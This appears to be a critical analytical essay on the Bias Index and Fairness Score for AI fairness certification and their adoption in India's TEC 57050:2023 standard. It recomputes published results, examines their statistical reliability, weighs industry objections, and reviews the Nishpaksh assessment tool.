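Balancing the German Credit data raised the score from 0.8963 to 0.9136 and turned a fail into a pass. The model's predictions became slightly less even, however. Using only EOD, EMOD and AOD, the two scores are

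Original: 1 − √[(0.0679² + 0.1333² + 0.1006²)/3] = 0.896

Balanced: 1 − √[(0.0890² + 0.1670² + 0.0390²)/3] = 0.888

Both error gaps grew after balancing. In the original run, the model recognised creditworthy men more often than creditworthy women. After balancing, it recognised creditworthy women more often, but still wrongly passed bad-risk men more often than bad-risk women. The two gaps now had opposite signs and partly cancelled out in AOD, whose magnitude fell from 0.1006 to 0.0390. Without that cancellation, the prediction-only score would have dropped further.

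The improvement was in the balance of the training data, but a bank that saw the new certificate would probably assume the developer had made the model fairer to applicants.

### Health Insurance fails without "significant" bias

Agarwal and his co-authors report no significant gender bias in the Health Insurance data, but its Fairness Score of 0.8878 is below their pass mark and its Bias Index of 0.1122 is above the limit. They report bias in the original German Credit data, which has a higher Fairness Score. These findings contradict their claim that the score correctly identifies fair systems.

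The failure is due to DI, which accounts for 98% of the squared deviation. The published SPD of −0.0343 and DI of 0.7519 imply that about 13.8% of men and 10.4% of women were interested in vehicle insurance, a gap of only 3.4 percentage points. The four-fifths rule is just as strict about rare outcomes. Raghavan and Kim point out that hiring rates of 2% and 1.5% violate it, while rates of 90% and 73% satisfy it.

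The "favourable outcome" here may also not be a benefit. The label records a customer's interest in buying a product, so the difference between men and women may simply reflect what they wanted.

If the insurer withheld its training data, the auditor would calculate

1 − √[(0.0113² + 0.0098² + 0.0008²)/3] = 0.991.

The same model's score would go from failing to nearly perfect, so a developer with skewed data has a strong incentive to use step 11. A note about missing measures may do little to offset a score of 0.991.

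Even that score may not mean much. Since fewer than 14% of either group were interested, a model that predicted "not interested" for everyone would be right more than 86% of the time and have an EOD, EMOD and AOD of 0. The researchers don't report the model's accuracy or its error rates for each group, so readers can't tell whether the model treated the groups equally or just rarely predicted interest from anyone.

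### How much could be chance

The German Credit result depends on very few people. The public dataset has 1,000 records, including 109 women with the "bad risk" label, so a random 15% test set would contain about 16 of these women. If the original model had wrongly passed one more of them, the women's rate would have risen by 1/16, or 0.0625. EMOD would have fallen from 0.1333 to 0.0708 and AOD would have changed from −0.1006 to −0.0694. The score would then be

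1 − √[(0.0854² + 0.1184² + 0.0679² + 0.0708² + 0.0694²)/5] = 0.915.

One extra mistake would have raised the score by more than balancing did.

The test set would also contain about 29 men with the "bad risk" label. If the model wrongly passed about half of each group, the standard error of EMOD would be √[0.25 × (1/16 + 1/29)] = 0.16. A gap of 0.3 in either direction could arise by chance even if the model treated both groups equally. The published values of 0.1333 and 0.1670 are too uncertain to show a bias or a change in bias.

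The paper reports one score for each run, with no error margins. Both the data split and the random forest involve chance, so repeating a run would give a somewhat different score. The researchers could have repeated each run a hundred times and reported the range of scores. A certifier could then require nearly all of those scores to be above 0.9.

Raghavan and Kim caution that significance tests can miss real discrimination in a small dataset and find a trivial gap statistically significant in a very large one. They recommend considering the size of a gap together with the evidence that it isn't due to chance.

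The paper also leaves unclear whether the researchers balanced the data before or after splitting it. If they balanced first, the test set could contain artificial records blended from the same people's data as records in the training set, and the error gaps would then partly reflect errors on artificial applicants. The paper's description suggests this order, because it treats each balanced version as a separate dataset and lists the split among the steps for every dataset.

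The figures suggest instead that the researchers split the data first and balanced only the training part, which is better practice. SPD is exactly 0.0000 for the balanced attribute in all four runs, and a random 85% of a balanced dataset would rarely be balanced to four decimal places. But they may have balanced the whole dataset and calculated SPD before splitting it. Outsiders can't check, because the paper lists code availability as "not applicable".

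## Use in India's telecom standard, and the response from industry and researchers

TEC began consulting on a fairness framework on 22 February 2022, the month after the preprint appeared. In its announcement, reproduced in Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*, TEC described a voluntary assessment and invited suggestions on how to assess different types of AI system. It also asked which fairness metrics companies already used, according to India's technology industry association, nasscom (2022).

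TEC issued a draft standard at the end of December 2022 and the final version, TEC 57050:2023, on 7 July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia. The final version, which came about eighteen months after the 2022 preprint, includes the Bias Index and the Fairness Score, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to that paper.

Avinash Agarwal helped invent the Fairness Score and was also an official at TEC, which adopted it. BSA (2023), a trade group for software companies, addressed its comments on the first consultation and on the draft to him as TEC's deputy director general for convergence and broadcasting. The file number of the consultation letter includes "C&B", presumably the initials of his division. This suggests that he ran the consultation, but it doesn't prove that he wrote the standard. Because he was receiving objections to a score he had helped invent, TEC's decision to adopt it is not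 independent evidence that it works.

### From twelve steps to three

Agarwal and colleagues describe the standard as a three-step process. It overlaps with the 2022 procedure as follows:

| Step in the standard | What the assessor does | Nearest steps in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bias risk assessment | Uses a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias as high, medium or low | None |
| Metrics and thresholds | Chooses measures that suit the system's use and sets acceptable values | Step 3 |
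| Bias testing | Tests the system in several scenarios and calculates the Bias Index and Fairness Score | Steps 4 to 9 |

The questionnaire is the main addition. Its result helps determine how much test data the assessor needs, how varied the data should be and how much bias is acceptable. The 2022 paper let auditors narrow or widen the ±0.1 tolerance band but gave them little guidance on when to do so. Under the standard, a model that decides on loans would presumably face a stricter threshold than one that recommends ringtones.

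Varying thresholds with risk is sensible, but it makes verdicts harder to compare. Two systems with a score of 0.92 could get different results, so a buyer would need to know the threshold as well as the score. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Prakash and colleagues, who built a tool for the standard, give the standard's pass marks or mention the paper's limits of 0.1 and 0.9.

The standard also adds scenario testing, which checks a system under conditions that might arise in real use, both before and after deployment. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers tested each model only on one random sample of the records that had supplied its training data. Under the standard, a bank whose past customers mostly lived in cities might test its model on rural applicants. Such tests could catch what the standard calls emergent bias, which appears when a system moves into a new setting. The 2022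 procedure could catch this bias only at recertification, if at all.

The standard also covers the system's interface and computing infrastructure, as well as its training data and predictions. Agarwal and Agarwal took a similar approach in the same month that TEC issued its draft, proposing separate benchmarks for seven layers of AI development. They argued that "a single monolithic end-to-end standardised process may not be feasible". If they are right, the standard's use of one score for the whole system is odd. A badly designed interface could exclude older applicants without affecting any of the five measures, because people who never complete an application don't appear in the test data.

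### What industry objected to

BSA's members include Microsoft, IBM and Adobe. The preprint lists Adobe as Harsh Agarwal's employer. The group supported a voluntary framework but opposed much of the draft. It pointed out that the draft prescribed how to score and test systems even though it accepted that the right metric depends on context. In its first submission, in March 2022, BSA had urged TEC to explain how to choose between metrics rather than endorse particular ones, because it is generally impossible to satisfy them all at once.

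TEC kept the scores but left the choice of measures open, which only partly answers the objection. The earlier calculations for race in the Adult data show that the choice of measures can change the Bias Index tenfold. Combining a flexible choice of measures with a standard-looking score may bring the disadvantages of both flexibility and standardization, since buyers will assume that scores are comparable when they aren't. But BSA's alternative has no common scale, so it wouldn't help a bank choose between two loan programs.

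BSA also wanted developers to assess their own systems. It argued that there was no consensus on how to audit AI for bias, that no professional body trained or governed auditors, and that outside firms might misuse sensitive data. It expected audit quality to vary widely and depend on price.

BSA's members would be among the companies facing these audits, so they have an interest in avoiding them. The lack of agreed criteria is also a reason to write some, as TEC was doing. The warning about quality is more convincing, because the 2022 procedure leaves open which attributes, groups and test data to use, and an auditor who wants repeat business from a developer has a reason to choose ones that favour that developer. Self-assessment would make this problem worse, though, because the developer would make every choice itself.

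The draft said that regulators in some sectors might require certification from third-party auditors. BSA said this would undermine the voluntary nature of the standard. The concern is realistic, because Agarwal and his co-authors expect in their 2022 paper that governments will make certificates a condition of purchase. A company that sells mainly to government would then have little choice but to get certified.

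BSA also wanted the standard to divide responsibilities between developers and their customers according to what each knows. A developer knows where the training data came from but usually not how a customer uses the system after buying it, while the customer knows which people the system is used to assess and what they complain about. The paper's procedure lacks this division of responsibilities. Agarwal and colleagues say the final standard covers testing after deployment, but they don't say who has to do it.

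TEC may have acted on some of the smaller complaints. BSA objected that the draft did not identify the stages of the "AI lifecycle", and Agarwal and colleagues list data collection, training, validation and deployment among the stages in the final standard. BSA also wanted the standard to apply only to high-risk systems, but TEC instead adjusts the assessment to the level of risk. The draft had already begun to do this with a checklist for classifying risk.

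The response from nasscom (2023) was warmer. It welcomed uniform metrics but doubted that the draft would work in every sector, because what counts as fair depends on the field and the use. It suggested trials with the telecom, banking and securities regulators, and on AI tools the government already used, such as Digi Yatra for airport passengers and the system for "faceless" income tax assessment. This was probably the most useful suggestion either group made, because the 2022 paper had tested its method only on public datasets, not on a working system. However, Digi Yatra would have been a difficult trial because it relies on face recognition, while the standard focuses on data in tables.

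The association also suggested that TEC consider labels based on the Fairness Score, to give end users more information. This suggestion fits poorly with the association's point about sectors. A loan applicant couldn't learn from a label of "0.93" which groups the auditor compared, and couldn't sensibly compare it with the label on a hiring system. A label that showed the Bias Index for each attribute would be more useful, though harder to read.

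These criticisms are about the standard and would apply to almost any prescribed score. BSA's letter and nasscom's published summary of its comments don't mention the 2022 paper or examine its formulas. Neither group raised the dominance of DI or the way extra attributes can dilute a bias.

### Nishpaksh and its "fair" baseline

After publishing the standard, TEC signed agreements with two universities, IIIT Delhi and Amrita, to develop assessment tools and a framework for certification. Researchers at IIIT Delhi then worked with Avinash Agarwal to build a tool called Nishpaksh, with funding from IndiaAI, a government programme. It takes the user through the questionnaire, the choice of measures and thresholds, and the tests, then produces a report.

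Nishpaksh improves on the 2022 experiments by resampling the data repeatedly to put a 95% confidence interval around its measures, so an auditor can see how much of a gap might be due to chance. For a dataset as small as German Credit, this could prevent a certificate from depending on one or two applicants.

Prakash and colleagues tested the tool on COMPAS, the data on reoffending, with three logistic regression models. They trained a "baseline (fair)" model under a constraint meant to equalise the groups' rates of favourable predictions. The other two models used race-related or gender-related information without any such constraint. These are the published results, where "DI minus 1" is the distance of DI from its ideal value and "equalised odds" is meant to add up the sizes of the two error gaps:

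| Model | SPD | DI minus 1 | EOD | AOD | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.187 | 0.753 | 0.226 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| Race-bias | 0.106 | 0.368 | 0.094 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Gender-bias | −0.287 | −0.699 | −0.368 | −0.273 | 0.273 |

Prakash and colleagues say the baseline is the closest to parity, but all five of its gaps are larger than those of the race-bias model. The baseline's DI of 1.753 means the privileged group got the favourable prediction 75% more often, the kind of gap the constraint was supposed to remove. Either the constraint failed or the paper lists the results under the wrong models.

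The mistake matters because Nishpaksh's published formula for the Bias Index measures each model's distance from the baseline instead of from the ideal values. The paper prints no Bias Index or Fairness Score for any of the models, but the table contains enough to calculate the index. For the race-bias model, the distance from the baseline is

√[(0.081² + 0.385² + 0.132² + 0.102² + 0.102²)/5] = 0.196,

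and the distance from the ideal values is

√[(0.106² + 0.368² + 0.094² + 0.074² + 0.074²)/5] = 0.182.

The same calculations for the other models, plus a version that restores the 2022 paper's order of division for DI, give:

| Model | BI from the baseline | BI from ideal values | BI from ideal values, with DI as in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.378 | 0.258 |
| Race-bias | 0.196 | 0.182 | 0.144 |
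| Gender-bias | 0.761 | 0.414 | 1.073 |

The baseline is perfect when measured from itself, but about twice as biased as the race-bias model when measured from the ideal values. Changing the direction of DI also raises the gender-bias model's index from 0.414 to 1.073, which would make a Fairness Score for gender alone negative.

A baseline could still help. When groups have different base rates, no useful model can bring every gap to zero, so the best achievable model might be a more realistic target. But someone would first have to check that the baseline was fair, and every auditor of a given kind of system would have to use the same one. If developers supplied their own baselines, a biased model could score well by resembling a biased baseline.

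It is also doubtful whether this formula complies with the standard. Agarwal and colleagues say that the standard's Bias Index compares a system with "ideal fairness values". Avinash Agarwal co-wrote both papers, so the difference may be a slip in the Nishpaksh paper rather than a deliberate change. Either way, an auditor who followed the printed formula would produce scores that are not comparable with those in the 2022 paper.

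The table also wrongly gives equalised odds and AOD the same size for every model. Under the paper's own formulas, equalised odds must be at least twice the size of AOD, because AOD halves the sum of the same two gaps. The correct values for equalised odds, calculated from EOD and AOD, would be 0.352, 0.148 and 0.546.

Prakash and colleagues also code reoffending as 1, the favourable value in their formulas. Under that coding, the SPD of 0.106 would mean that the race-bias model predicted reoffending more often for white defendants than for others. That would be surprising, since about 39% of the white defendants in the public dataset reoffended within two years, compared with about 48% of the rest. The researchers probably counted a prediction of not reoffending as favourable in their calculations. An auditor who followed the written coding would count a prediction of reoffending as favourable.

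The COMPAS test therefore shows that the software can calculate group differences, but not that it can distinguish a fairer model from a less fair one.

### Images, text and language models

The standard focuses on supervised learning from tabular data, and Nishpaksh handles only this kind of learning, according to IIIT Delhi. This excludes chatbots, image generators and most other AI systems that people now use directly. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues proposed that TEC extend the standard to images, free text and large language models.

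For images, they suggest recording visible characteristics in a table so that an auditor can count how often each group appears. They also suggest testing a model on several datasets and checking which parts of a picture influence its answer. They warn that vague labels such as "non-white" can hide the diversity within a group, a weakness of the 2022 paper's own race comparison on the Adult dataset.

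For text, one of their proposed tests swaps the gendered words in a passage, such as "he" and "she", and checks whether the model performs equally well on both versions. Another, the Word Embedding Association Test, uses the lists of numbers that represent words in a model to measure whether "engineer", for instance, is closer to male words than to female ones. For language models, they add tests that compare how likely a model is to produce two sentences that differ only in the group mentioned, and tests that check whether its writing is more hostile about some groups than others.

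The swapping test would be the easiest to fit into the existing scheme, because it produces a difference in performance with an ideal value of 0. The others are harder because auditors would need to put word associations, sentence probabilities and hostility ratings on comparable scales before averaging them. Otherwise the measure with the widest range would dominate, as DI does now. Agarwal and colleagues don't explain how to do this, and they report no experiments. An association between "engineer" and "he" inside a model also may not affect how the model treats a woman who asks for career advice, so an auditor would still need to test the advice.

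The two measures may also find their way into international rules. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is working on a recommendation for rating conversational AI, with support from India and the telecom company Orange. ITU's *Framework for quality evaluation of conversational AI (C-AI) system* (2020) proposes performance indicators that would feed into an "Artificial Intelligence Quotient". The public summary concerns service quality and doesn't mention the Bias Index or the Fairness Score, and only ITU members can read the full draft. India's Department of Telecommunications submitted a revised text on 27 May 2026, according to ITU (2026), and the editors posted another draft on 15 June. The ITU has not yet adopted the recommendation.

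### Independent research and certificates

Most of the later papers that discuss the score come from its authors, though the work of Arthur and colleagues is an exception. Avinash Agarwal co-wrote the seven-layer model, the 2025 extension proposal, the Nishpaksh paper and *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), which cites the TEC standard as an example of a structured assessment procedure. He and his colleagues have kept developing the idea in these papers, but none repeats the original experiments with different auditors.

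A search of arXiv for papers citing the 2022 work found no independent replication and no critique devoted to the score. Such work may exist in journals the search didn't cover. The lack of published criticism is weak evidence for the method, because few outsiders seem to have examined it.

There is little sign of certification either. The last of Agarwal and Nene's five layers, after laws, standards, procedures and tools, is a "certification ecosystem" of developers and auditors. India now has a standard and a tool, but neither Prakash and colleagues nor IIIT Delhi names a product that has earned a certificate. AIKosh, the Indian government's platform for AI resources, shows 1,100 views and four downloads for Nishpaksh. Developers can also get the code from GitHub, so the number of users may be higher.
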